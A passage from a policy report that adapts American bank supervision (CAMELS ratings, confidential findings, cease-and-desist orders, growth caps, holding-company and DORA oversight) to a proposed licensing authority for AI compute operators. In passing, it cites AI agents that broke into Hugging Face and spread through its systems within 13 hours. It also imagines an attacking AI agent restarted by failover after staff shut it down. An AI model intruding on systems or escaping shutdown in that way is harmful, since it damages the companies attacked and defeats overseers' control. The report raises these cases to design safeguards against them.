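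The FFIEC acknowledges that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their rating, but expects the consequences to be modest. It may be better to keep the weight on Management and require better evidence for the score. American Banker's *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* argues that supervisors should judge managers on observable behaviour, compare it over time and with similar firms, and show how it could credibly lead to material harm.

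### An illustrative rating for compute operators

No published proposal appears to set out a CAMELS-style rating for compute operators. The version below is an illustration. It keeps the scale from 1 to 5 but replaces most of the financial components with controls that an examiner could test:

| Component | What examiners would test | What might earn a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility security | Count the chips and try to get past the locks and the barriers between tenants | Testers reach another tenant's machines |
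| Customer screening | Pick customers at random and verify their owners independently | The operator has misidentified several large customers |
| Workload visibility | Compare tenants' declared work with power and traffic records | The operator keeps the records but nobody looks at them |
| Incident response | Trace past alerts to a decision, and time the disconnection of a dummy customer | Staff cannot disconnect a customer for hours |
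| Management | Check whether managers find problems themselves and fix them on time | Managers repeatedly ignore their own auditors |
| Financial resilience | Review cash, debts and dependence on one customer | The operator is cutting security staff to pay its lenders |

A compute operator that is short of cash may accept customers it would otherwise refuse, so its financial resilience would matter for a different reason than a bank's does.

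To avoid double counting, examiners would score a fault once, under the control that failed. They would lower the Management score only if managers should have found the fault earlier or were slow to fix it. For the same reason, a compute authority should score how managers respond to auditors and examiners, a factor the FFIEC wants to drop.

Now take an invented neocloud with 40,000 chips that wants to add 20,000. Its building is secure, its customer files are accurate and its finances are strong. Examiners ask it to disconnect a dummy customer on a weekday afternoon, and the staff do it in six minutes. They repeat the test without warning at two in the morning, and it takes nine hours, because the engineer on duty has no authority to cut off a customer and cannot reach anyone who does. The scores are:

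- Facility security: 1
- Customer screening: 2
- Workload visibility: 2
- Incident response: 4
- Management: 2
- Financial resilience: 1

The average is exactly 2, which at a bank would mean "fundamentally sound", but under the banking convention the 4 would normally limit the composite to 3 at best. A compute authority should give the company a composite of 4. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than 13 hours, so a nine-hour delay would have used up most of the time available to stop them.

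At a bank, a strength in one area can partly make up for a weakness in another, as when ample capital absorbs the losses from bad loans. Good physical security and healthy profits would not shorten those nine hours. The authority could therefore require that the composite rating be no better than the worst score for facility security, customer screening or incident response. This limit would not apply to workload visibility, because encryption and tenants' privacy restrict what even a careful operator can see.

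Under this rule, the company would get the same composite as one that had failed every test, which may look harsh. But the component scores would still show the difference, and the company could recover quickly. If it let its night staff disconnect customers and passed another surprise test three weeks later, its incident response score and composite could both rise to 2. Until then, the authority would not let it add the new chips.

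### Calibration, gaming and false precision

Bank ratings can be checked against hundreds of failures, but a compute authority would start with no comparable record. Cole and Gunther say that a statistical model like theirs needs 50 to 100 failures to make accurate forecasts, and even banking often had too few. From the mid-1930s until the early 1980s, no more than 20 American banks failed in any year. The agencies introduced the ratings in 1979, so at first they had few modern failures to learn from and relied on examiners' judgment.

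A compute authority could check its scores against the number of customers that operators misidentify. The scores would be useful only if operators rated 2 for customer screening later misidentified far fewer customers than operators rated 4. Even then, nobody could say how much the better screening reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The authority could reasonably use such scores to decide where to send examiners or whether to allow an operator more chips. The FDIC also uses its ratings to set insurance premiums, but a compute authority could not, because it would have no failure rate to base the price on.

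Operators will also try to raise their scores without becoming safer. A bank that raises capital to improve its score does become safer, but an operator that rehearses disconnecting dummy customers may get better only at the rehearsal. Examiners could vary the tests and run them at unexpected times, as in the two-in-the-morning test. They should not reward an operator for reporting few incidents, since the easiest way to do that is to stop looking for them. The authority would have to publish what it scores, so operators know what to improve, but keep the details of the tests secret.

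A single number can also look more exact than the evidence behind it. Even at banks, 89 per cent of observed ratings are a 1 or 2, and the biggest change in consequences comes between 2 and 3. A new authority might therefore begin with three grades: acceptable, needs correction and unacceptable. The invented neocloud would be unacceptable on incident response, and the same rule would make its overall grade unacceptable. The authority could add finer grades later if they proved predictive.

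Each grade should also show the date of its test and expire after a set period. The bank research suggests that a rating starts to lose its advantage over fresh data after about six months. Nobody has measured how quickly a compute rating would become outdated, but an operator can replace its largest customer in less than six months. Customer screening might need a new test every quarter and whenever a large tenant arrives, while a grade for the building's locks could last a year.

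## Confidential findings and penalties short of losing the charter

When examiners find a problem at a bank, they normally tell only the bank. The managers usually fix it, and the public never learns about it. If the managers refuse, the agency can impose penalties, and the more severe ones are public.

### What counts as confidential

*Confidential supervisory information* (CSI) covers what examiners write about a bank and much of what the bank tells them. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* lists examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions and internal bank documents that discuss supervisory matters.

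The agency decides who may see this information, even though it concerns the bank. A national bank can show its examination report to its own directors, lawyers and auditors, but it needs the OCC's permission to show it to most other people, including a company that wants to buy the bank. A bank with the top rating cannot advertise that rating.

Whether a document counts as confidential supervisory information (CSI) can depend on who holds it. In a proposal to change its disclosure rules, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan. The copy a bank sends to its examiners would be CSI, but the original on the bank's own computer would not.

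The OCC defends secrecy on two grounds. Banks would tell examiners less if they expected the public to find out, and examiners would soften their criticism. Disclosure could also drive away customers and investors, and might start a run. A bank rated 4 may recover if it has a year to raise capital, but probably not if its depositors see the rating first.

Because findings are confidential, outsiders cannot judge the supervisor. If a bank stays healthy, they cannot tell whether its examiners prevented a disaster or wasted the managers' time. Tarullo adds that it is hard for agency heads to monitor their own examiners, and for Congress and the public to hold the agency heads to account.

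### Proposals to share more

The FDIC and the OCC both proposed looser rules in 2026 for sharing confidential supervisory information (CSI). The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published in June, explains that the agency routinely approves many requests, so making banks ask first wastes time. Under the proposal, a bank with a business reason could share CSI with its affiliates without asking. It could also share CSI with its lawyers, auditors, majority shareholder and service providers if they signed a confidentiality agreement that the FDIC could enforce in court.

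The OCC followed with its own proposal in August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) notes that both proposals would, for the first time, clearly let a bank share CSI with a potential merger partner. The OCC would be stricter about service providers, which would have to accept its enforcement powers. The law firm expects this requirement to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The OCC would also delete a reference to criminal penalties, which it thinks has discouraged lawful disclosure.

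Most of these changes would help banks and their business partners. The public would gain mainly from a provision under which the OCC would generally release records on request after 25 years. A 2026 examination report could then be read in 2051, too late for voters to use it to judge today's examiners. Mondaq reports that Senator Bill Hagerty wants banks to be free to share CSI confidentially with members of Congress. That would allow some oversight much sooner, although banks would presumably share the findings that made their examiners look unreasonable.

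Neither agency appears to have adopted its proposal. The OCC's was still pending on 19 October, when Meyerson and Allexon (2026) wrote about it in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*.

### Which secrets a compute authority should keep

A compute operator has no depositors, so a bad rating could not cause a bank run. Some customers might leave, and lenders might charge an indebted neocloud more. But customers usually need time to move their work, and those who leave because of poor security are responding sensibly.

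Candour matters as much at a compute operator as it does at a bank. An examiner who reviews incident logs depends on staff to record alerts honestly, and staff would record fewer if each alert could become a news story.

Published findings could also help attackers. If an authority announced that an operator's night staff could not disconnect a customer, criminals would know when to strike. Examiners would also see which AI developers rent which machines, and a competitor could use that information, if it were published, to guess when a new model was coming.

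Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that bank regulators will limit how they send and store the most sensitive exam data, sometimes by reviewing it at the bank, and will notify banks within 72 hours if their data is compromised. A compute examiner could likewise read the customer list at the operator's office and take away only the conclusions.

These reasons support hiding the details of a weakness until the operator has fixed it, but they do not support a delay of 25 years. An authority could publish a redacted version of each finding 90 days after the repair and publish totals for the industry each year. If an operator had not fixed a serious weakness within a year, the authority could announce that fact without describing the weakness.

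Large tenants need to learn of confidential findings sooner. The OCC's proposed definition of a service provider excludes a bank's customers. If a compute authority copied that definition, a hospital might not know that the barriers around its rented machines had failed a test. The authority should let operators share such findings with affected tenants under a confidentiality agreement.

### From a suggestion to a closure

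An agency can respond to a problem with anything from a suggestion to closing the bank. The example in the table is an invented bank that has lent too much to the owners of office buildings.

| Step | Public? | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | No | Examiners suggest that reports to the board should show office loans separately. The bank may decline. |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | No | The bank has not revalued the offices for three years, and a foreseeable fall in prices would badly damage its capital. Examiners require it to correct this. |
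| Private agreement | No | The bank is slow to act, so its directors sign a commitment to revalue every building by June. |
| Cease-and-desist order | Yes | The bank misses the deadline. The agency orders it to stop making office loans until it has the valuations. |
| Fine | Yes | The bank recklessly continues to lend, and the agency fines it for each day. |
| Removal | Yes | The agency removes the head of property lending, who falsified valuations. |
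| Growth limit | Yes, if in a formal order | The agency forbids the bank to hold more assets than it had at the end of last year. |
| Mandatory action | Usually | Borrowers default and capital falls below the minimum. The law requires the bank to submit a plan to rebuild it. |
| Receivership | Yes | The bank's capital is almost gone. The authorities close it, and the FDIC takes control and looks for a buyer. |

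An agency can skip steps or combine several in one order. It has the least choice when a bank's capital runs low. Since 1991, federal law has imposed tighter restrictions on an insured bank as its capital falls. Once the bank's equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the agency must normally appoint a receiver within 90 days.

Publicity is itself a penalty, because customers and investors can read a cease-and-desist order. A bank therefore has a reason to resolve a problem while it is still a confidential MRA, even if it thinks the examiners are wrong.

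### Why Congress added the middle steps

At first, the FDIC had much the same problem as the 19th-century Comptroller because it could only end a bank's deposit insurance. Its main enforcement statute still has the heading "Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution".

Suppose that in 1960 an insured bank was making careless loans to its president's friends. An examiner could tell the bank to stop. If the president refused, the FDIC could threaten to end the bank's insurance, but the threat might frighten away the depositors the FDIC was meant to protect, so a president who understood this could ignore the examiner.

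In 1966 Congress let the banking agencies issue cease-and-desist orders and remove bank officials. In 1978 it added fines and widened the removal power. Tarullo concludes that in most respects the agencies no longer have to rely on remedies too drastic to use when they supervise banks.

Written criticism like the MRA was normal before the agencies had moderate penalties to back it up. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, a joint rule the OCC and FDIC issued in August 2026, cites examiners' instructions from 1951 that describe such findings as one of the most important parts of an examination report. A compute authority would need both written criticism and moderate penalties from the start, because it would have no tradition of obedience to rely on.

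### The new definition of an unsafe practice

An agency can issue a cease-and-desist order against a bank for an *unsafe or unsound practice*, but Congress never defined the term. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, a savings regulator, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" were abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds.

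The OCC and FDIC rule took effect on 2 November 2026 and sets a stricter test. A bank's conduct is an unsafe or unsound practice only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

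Financial condition here covers every CAMELS component except Management. The agencies declined to define "likely" as a percentage, but a merely possible harm does not count.

The test for an MRA is easier to meet. The conduct must still be imprudent, but examiners only have to show that the same kinds of harm could reasonably be expected under current or foreseeable conditions. They can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law without showing financial harm. The agencies say they will reserve this for substantive violations, such as systemic breaches or misconduct by insiders.

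Examiners can still tell a bank to correct a violation that does not merit an MRA. Any other weakness below the MRA standard is an observation, which the bank need not act on. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), most findings will now be observations. Examiners cannot turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it, but they can consider the underlying weakness when they rate the bank.

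A bank must correct an MRA, but under the rule, failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To issue an order, the agency must therefore show that the original weakness meets the stricter test, unless it has other grounds, such as a violation of law.

The new definition does not apply to individual managers. The agencies dropped that part of their proposal because one person could rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so someone who lent carelessly there might have escaped punishment and moved to a smaller bank. The Federal Reserve has adopted similar standards only as guidance, and state supervisors have not changed theirs.

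Supporters of the rule say examiners had spent too much time on paperwork and other non-financial matters. Opponents reply that once material harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. They also warn that the test would miss unlikely but very damaging events, and that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answer that this last claim doesn't match their supervisory experience, and that examiners can still act early by using MRAs.

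The agencies say the test for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA) could have covered Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022. But the bank failed with earlier findings unresolved, so the power to issue another might not have saved it.

### Why a financial test would fit computing badly

An operator might earn $350 million a year from a tenant whose owners it cannot identify. If examiners estimate a 1 per cent chance that the tenant will launch a cyberattack in the next year, and expect such an attack to cost other people $10 billion, the expected harm for that year is $100 million. The authority therefore has good reason to act.

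Under the bank definition, the authority could not call this unsafe. The attack would mainly hurt people outside the company, while the rent improves the operator's earnings. Even if the test counted harm to outsiders, a 1 per cent chance would not make the harm "likely".

Banking has a milder version of the same problem. One commenter on the OCC and FDIC rule warned that a large bank could cause or spread a problem without suffering much financial damage itself. The agencies replied that risk to the wider system is a separate concept and outside the rule's scope. Excluding that risk may be defensible for banks, because a bank's own losses are often part of what endangers others, but not for compute operators.

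The two tests would differ on cybersecurity, for example. The agencies accept that outdated, unpatched software could make a bank unsafe, because criminals often exploit it and the bank pays for the disruption and repairs. If the same weakness let a thief copy an AI model from a rented cluster, the operator might lose one customer, while the public could face the consequences for years.

A better definition for computing would cover conduct that falls below accepted security practice and creates a reasonably foreseeable risk of severe harm to people outside the company. This definition is closer to Horne's description than to the 2026 rule. Operators could reasonably object that an examiner can imagine a disaster following from almost any weakness. Bank examiners can compare a bank's conduct with long-established standards of prudence, but cloud companies have no equally settled standards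 for vetting dangerous customers.

The authority could reduce this problem by publishing minimum standards and treating a breach as grounds for a finding, as bank examiners can with a violation of law. For example, it could require every large operator to be able to disconnect a customer within 15 minutes at any hour. An examiner who found that the process took nine hours could issue a finding without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The broader definition would then cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the authority wrote the standards.

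### A cap on new chips

A growth limit is probably the easiest bank penalty to adapt for compute operators. No government appears to have imposed one on an operator for failing a safety examination, so the details have to come from analysis.

Suppose the neocloud that failed its disconnection test has 40,000 H100s and has already ordered the other 20,000. The authority could forbid it to switch on the new chips until it passes. Existing customers would notice nothing. If each new chip could earn $2 an hour, the company would lose $960,000 in revenue for each day of delay. By comparison, the banking statute's middle tier of fines allows up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

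The authority should measure total computing power instead of counting chips. Otherwise the company could replace all 40,000 with chips three times as fast and triple its capacity without breaking the cap. The BIS measure of chip speed, which export officials already use, would avoid this. By that measure the company has about 630 million units. It could replace old chips with faster ones as long as it stayed below that total. The cap would also have to include machines the company leases from others.

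Examiners could use delivery records and the electricity meter to check compliance. They should also say in advance what would end the cap, such as passing three surprise tests in two months. Under the OCC's new procedures, examiners must close an MRA once they have confirmed the repair, without waiting to see whether it lasts. That rule would be risky for a compute authority, because staff can prepare for one test and forget the procedure a month later.

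Some caps could be automatic, like the restrictions on banks that are short of capital. If an operator could not account for 2 per cent of its chips, for example, the law could stop it from adding more until it found them. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but managers could not lobby an examiner to overlook the breach.

A cap on growth at least keeps a bank from increasing its total lending, but a compute operator under a chip cap may already have enough machines to train a dangerous model. The cap would put pressure on the managers without making those 40,000 chips any safer. If the danger came from a current tenant, the authority would need to order the operator to disconnect that tenant. The cap would also have little effect on a company with no plans to expand.

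### Receivership has no ready equivalent

When an American bank fails, the FDIC usually finds another bank to take over its deposits, often over a weekend. Most customers can keep using their accounts, but the shareholders normally lose their investment. Because the authorities can remove a bank's owners without cutting off all its customers, the threat of closure is more believable than it was in the 19th century.

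A compute authority could not easily do the same. A deposit is an entry in a ledger, so another bank can take it over by copying the records. A customer's AI system may depend on one cloud company's chips, network and software, and moving it could take months. There may be no other company with enough spare machines to take on the customers of one of the largest hyperscalers.

The authority would also lack the FDIC's experience and money. The FDIC has an insurance fund and staff whose job is to close banks. No comparable agency knows how to run a 100-megawatt cluster or has a fund to pay the cluster's engineers and electricity bills while looking for a buyer.

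Ordinary bankruptcy would not fill the gap. It deals with companies that cannot pay their debts, while a dangerous operator may be profitable. If a neocloud did go bankrupt, the court would mainly try to recover money for creditors, and the highest bidder for the chips might be a company the authority would not license.

Congress could create a partial substitute by letting the authority appoint a temporary manager for a single data centre and requiring the authority's approval for any buyer of a licensed cluster. The manager could disconnect tenants and change security procedures but not sell the business. The operator would pay for the manager and keep a current list of which customers needed uninterrupted service and where each could move.

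A takeover would work best for a neocloud with one or two sites and a few large tenants. The new manager would need the cooperation of its staff, who know how to run the machines. At a hyperscaler, the authority might have to limit the takeover to one building or one group of tenants.

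## Supervising parent companies and suppliers

Most large American banks belong to corporate groups and depend on outside companies for much of their technology. A financially healthy bank can still get into trouble if its parent drains its money or a supplier's computers fail. Supervisors therefore examine some companies that have no bank charter. *Consolidated supervision* is oversight of a whole corporate group, including the parent and its other businesses.

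The biggest compute operators belong to corporate groups, some of which also sell software, advertising or groceries. A licensing authority would have to decide how much of each group to examine.

### How American law treats a bank's parent

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval before it takes control of a bank. Owning 25 per cent of any class of the bank's voting shares counts as control, and so does the power to choose most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a smaller shareholder has a controlling influence. The parent must then file reports and undergo its own examinations.

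The Act mostly confines the parent to financial businesses. The parent can own a consumer lender, and an insurer if it meets extra conditions, but generally not a supermarket chain. This is partly to stop a bank from lending cheaply to its owner's shops or refusing credit to their competitors. Congress has since restricted particular activities too. Tarullo cites the Volcker Rule, which, with some exceptions, bars an insured bank from affiliating with a firm that trades securities for its own profit.

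Other rules limit a bank's dealings with its *affiliates*, which are mainly its parent and the other companies the parent controls. Loans and certain other transactions with one affiliate generally cannot exceed 10 per cent of the bank's capital, and the limit for all affiliates together is 20 per cent. A bank with $1 billion in capital could lend its parent no more than $100 million. The loan would need collateral, and its terms would have to be at least as good for the bank as those of a similar loan to an unrelated company.

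A parent company is supposed to help its bank in a crisis. The Federal Reserve long expected parents to act as a *source of strength*, and Congress made this a legal duty in 2010. The duty is least useful when the parent is also in trouble.

The Federal Reserve also rates the largest groups separately from their banks' CAMELS ratings. The system it adopted in 2018 grades a group's capital, its liquidity, and its governance and controls, but gives no overall rating. A bank can therefore be rated well while its parent is rated poorly.

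### The industrial-bank exception

An *industrial bank* is a state-chartered bank, usually in Utah, that can take insured deposits. Since 1987 the Bank Holding Company Act has exempted its owners if the bank meets certain conditions, so a commercial company such as BMW can own one without giving up its main business or becoming a bank holding company. Larger industrial banks normally qualify by not offering ordinary chequing accounts.

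The FDIC and the state still examine the industrial bank, and the limits on its dealings with affiliates still apply. A rule that took effect in 2021 required certain new parent companies to agree to report to the FDIC, to let it examine them, and to support the bank's capital.

Supporters say commercial owners bring money and competition. Critics worry that nobody supervises the whole group, and that a retailer's problems could spread to its bank. Walmart applied to open an industrial bank in 2005 but withdrew its application in 2007 after strong opposition, including from other banks.

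This exception is a closer precedent for AI computing than the Bank Holding Company Act itself. If Congress copied the Act's limits on owning other businesses, Amazon would have to choose between its AI clusters and its retail business, even though selling the retail business would not make the clusters safer.

### How BCCI escaped its supervisors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was founded in 1972 and grew to operate in about 70 countries. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Senior managers ran much of the business from London. Different firms audited the two banks until 1987.

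Each authority could see only part of BCCI. The group used transfers between its companies to conceal trading losses and bad loans to favoured customers. Luxembourg was formally responsible for supervising the parent, but the group did very little business there. Regulators from several countries began meeting in the late 1980s to share information, but none took charge of supervising the whole group.

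American officials did not know how far the BCCI group extended. In 1982, investors bought the Washington bank company later called First American, after the Federal Reserve received assurances that BCCI would not control it. Some of the investors were secretly acting for BCCI.

Regulators closed BCCI in several countries on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported widespread fraud to the Bank of England. Later that year, Congress passed a law that generally requires a foreign bank to have consolidated supervision at home before it can open an American branch.

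A single supervisor might also have missed the fraud, because BCCI's managers falsified records and hid who owned shares. But that supervisor could have compared the two banks' books and asked why money kept moving between them. A compute operator with sites in several countries could likewise move a suspicious tenant to a site that no examiner is due to visit.

### Three ways to supervise a hyperscaler

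No published proposal appears to settle how much of a hyperscaler a compute authority should examine. Congress could choose among three designs:

- **Group supervision:** Examiners can question the parent and any of its businesses.
- **Ring-fencing:** The company must put its AI clusters into a separate subsidiary, which holds the licence and has its own board. *Ring-fencing* means separating one business from the rest of a group so that trouble elsewhere is less likely to reach it.
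- **Facility supervision:** Each data centre has its own licence and examination.

A hypothetical company sells groceries and advertising and runs 400,000 AI chips at ten sites. It owns six of the buildings and leases three. The tenth belongs to a joint venture in which the company has a 20 per cent stake, although the company's engineers operate all the machines there. The company also owns 30 per cent of an AI developer that rents half of the 400,000 chips.

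| Test | Group supervision | Ring-fencing | Facility supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared staff and networks | Examiners can follow them to head office | The subsidiary must copy them or buy them from its parent | Examiners see only the local staff and equipment |
| Leased sites | The landlord is outside the group | The landlord is outside the subsidiary | The licence can bind the landlord |
| Joint venture | A 20 per cent stake may not count as control | The company may leave the site outside the subsidiary | The licence covers the site whoever owns it |
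| Stake in the developer | Examiners can see both businesses | The parent may hold the shares and still influence the subsidiary | Site records may not show the stake |

The biggest weakness of supervising facilities individually is that they can share systems. Suppose one team at head office controls the administrator accounts for all ten of a company's sites. Every site could pass an inspection of its locks, and a thief with a stolen administrator password could still reach every cluster.

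Ring-fencing would deal with this only if the subsidiary had its own accounts and security staff. From 2019, Britain required its largest banks to separate everyday banking from most investment banking. The two parts could still share computer systems if the everyday bank's services would continue when another part of the group failed. A compute subsidiary could share systems on similar terms, but examiners would then need access to the parent as a supplier. Complete separation would cost more and might weaken security if it split up an experienced team.

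A group or subsidiary licence could require the operator to include inspection rights in its building leases. The joint venture needs a different definition of control. The company has 20 per cent of the votes, which is below the 25 per cent threshold in bank law, so the authority would have to argue over how much influence the company had. It would be simpler to require whoever can start and stop work on the machines to hold the licence.

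An operator that owns part of a developer has a conflict of interest. If it cuts the developer off, it loses rent and may reduce the value of its shares in the developer. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and supplies it with computing, has this conflict. Ring-fencing does not remove the conflict, because the parent owns the shares and probably appoints the subsidiary's board.

Bank law's 10 per cent limit on dealings with an affiliate would make little sense for companies that build clusters mainly for themselves. Its equal-terms rule would work better, because it could require the operator to treat affiliates as strictly as it treats unrelated customers. Examiners could take 20 past alerts about the affiliated developer and 20 about other large tenants, and compare how quickly staff acted on each set. They should apply the same test when the parent trains its own models.

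The best approach is probably to register every site, license the company that controls the machines, and let examiners question its parent about anything that affects the machines. They could ask about the security team, its budget and investments in tenants, but not about unrelated matters such as grocery prices. If a company kept obstructing examiners, Congress could require it to put the machines in a separate subsidiary. Supervising the wider group would matter much less for a neocloud with no other business.

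### American examiners at Amazon

Financial supervisors already have some authority over cloud companies, because banks use their services. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a regularly examined bank hires someone else to perform a service, regulators may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or starting to use the service, whichever comes first.

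Congress passed the Act in 1962 with services such as sorting cheques and posting interest in mind. Decades later, the question arose whether it also covered cloud storage. A Federal Reserve lawyer said the agency believed it could examine technology companies under the Act, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*.

Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in April 2019 and looked at its resilience and backup systems, according to Insurance Journal (2019), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article in Risk.net, calls this the first formal examination of a cloud company and says the Federal Reserve was hiring people for more visits to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

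The visit did not go smoothly. When officials later requested more documents, Amazon asked how they would store and use its data, who would see it and for how long, according to Banking Dive. An AI developer might ask the same questions about records of its training runs.

Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee broke into data that Capital One, a bank, kept on Amazon's cloud. According to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*, the examiners came from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch, which also oversaw Capital One, and they do not seem to have known about the break-in. They were reviewing backup systems and had no particular reason to find it. Cloud companies also commonly argue that customers are responsible for securing what they run, so an examiner can find the cloud company's own systems in order while a customer's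 are open to attack.

The Act gives American regulators no general authority over the rest of a cloud company's business. If Amazon stores a bank's accounts in one data hall and an AI developer trains a model in the next, the bank's contract with Amazon does not let examiners investigate the training.

### Europe's list of critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets the European Supervisory Authorities, three agencies that cover banking, insurance and securities markets, directly oversee the financial sector's most important technology suppliers. On 18 November 2025 the agencies designated 19 suppliers for this oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Insurance Journal, 2025). The list reproduced by PwC Legal also includes the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion, so this kind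 of oversight can extend to companies that rent out data-centre space.

The agencies identified these suppliers from registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A compute authority could similarly ask AI developers to list every operator they rent chips from. The authority could then see when a developer that reported honestly was splitting its work among several operators.

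The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes a yearly cycle of supervision similar to the one for a large bank. A dedicated examination team assesses each supplier's risks, meets its managers and investigates further where needed. Unlike the New York Fed's teams, the European teams share their annual plan with the company they oversee.

The agencies can demand records, enter premises and impose recurring financial penalties on a supplier that withholds information. They cannot order it to fix what they find, because their recommendations are not binding:

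1. The supplier gets 30 days to comment on how a draft recommendation would affect its customers outside finance.
2. After receiving the final version, it has 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal.
3. If the explanation is inadequate, the agencies publish the supplier's name and the type of non-compliance.
4. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial companies suspend or stop using the service.

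The last step pressures a supplier through customers that regulators already control. It would be much weaker against AI misuse, because the dangerous customer may be the one that most wants to stay with the supplier.

The agencies also have limited power outside the EU, where they can inspect a site only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. Otherwise they have to rely on the facts and documents available to them. If an American company kept its main control systems in Virginia, it could refuse to let European inspectors see them there.

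The agencies generally aim to designate a parent company, so they can oversee every subsidiary that serves European finance. But the published list names the European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited.

The first examinations have been slow. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* reports that all 19 suppliers are under audit. At Orange, the French telecoms company, the audit has lasted a year and covers the whole company, although the division that serves financial clients is Orange Business. Orange has reduced about 30 points of concern to nine, but does not expect the result before February 2027. Its legal director for marketing and regulation says the auditors needed time to understand the company,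 and hopes future audits will take three to five months. A new compute authority should expect a similar delay when it first examines a hyperscaler.

### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's regime grew out of a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the legal powers in 2023, but the Treasury did not designate the first companies until July 2026.

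The designated companies are subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can collect information from these companies and make and enforce rules for them. These powers are stronger than Europe's non-binding recommendations. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict. The designations took effect on 13 July, and the regulators do not appear to have published any findings yet.

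The British powers cover only important services to the financial sector and, according to the government, not the companies' wider operations. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate the cloud companies and the major AI companies by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The committee's aim, too, was to make financial services more resilient.

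### Why oversight of outages does not cover misuse

All three regimes are mainly meant to keep financial services running when a supplier has a problem. They cover cybersecurity, because an attack can stop a payment system or expose a bank's data. They don't address whether a cloud company's other customers are training dangerous models.

In July 2026, Europe's supervisors issued a statement on how financial companies should manage the technology risks that advanced AI creates. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement imposes no new legal duties on companies that supply AI.

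Supervisors who deal with outages also have much more evidence than a compute authority would. European financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and nearly a third began with a failure at an outside company, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. Supervisors can learn from such incident reports which backup arrangements work.

The two aims can conflict. To protect a bank from outages, a cloud company may set its systems to restart the bank's software automatically at another site. If an AI agent were attacking other companies, the same feature could restart it after staff had shut it down. A compute examiner would therefore need to check that an order to disconnect a customer applied at every site, including the backups.

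Congress could still adapt the *Bank Service Company Act*'s approach. If it adopted supervision of AI developers, as Wills proposes, it could let examiners follow a developer's work to any cluster the developer rents. Examiners could then compare the developer's account of a training run with the operator's records, without requiring the operator to hold a separate licence. But this would not cover a customer that hid its work or that the law did not treat as a developer. To find those customers, an authority would need power over the operator itself.

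## Matching the intensity of supervision to size

American bank oversight becomes stricter as a bank crosses a series of dollar thresholds, based mostly on total assets. A compute authority would also need thresholds, because it could not assign 20 examiners to every company that rents out chips. Before setting them, it would have to decide what to measure.

### The thresholds for banks

Regulators must normally conduct a full on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 months, but small banks that meet capital and management tests can go 18 months, as Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. Congress has repeatedly raised the size limit for the longer cycle. A law passed at the end of 2015 raised it from $500 million in assets to $1 billion, which let an estimated 611 institutions qualify, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Finalize Extended Exam Cycle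 for Small Banks* (2016). By early 2026 the limit was $3 billion, and in September the agencies doubled it to $6 billion to implement a new act of Congress. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) notes that examiners will still monitor these banks remotely between visits.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected banks with more than $50 billion in assets to extra rules on capital, liquidity and *stress tests*, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply the extra rules to banks with at least $100 billion after considering risks other than size, according to Simpson Thacher (2019).

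The Federal Reserve (2019) then sorted banks with $100 billion or more into four categories. Orrick (2019) gives the main dollar limits:

| Category | Which banks it covers |
|---|---|
| I | The American banks that matter most to the global financial system |
| II | Banks with $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | Banks with $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
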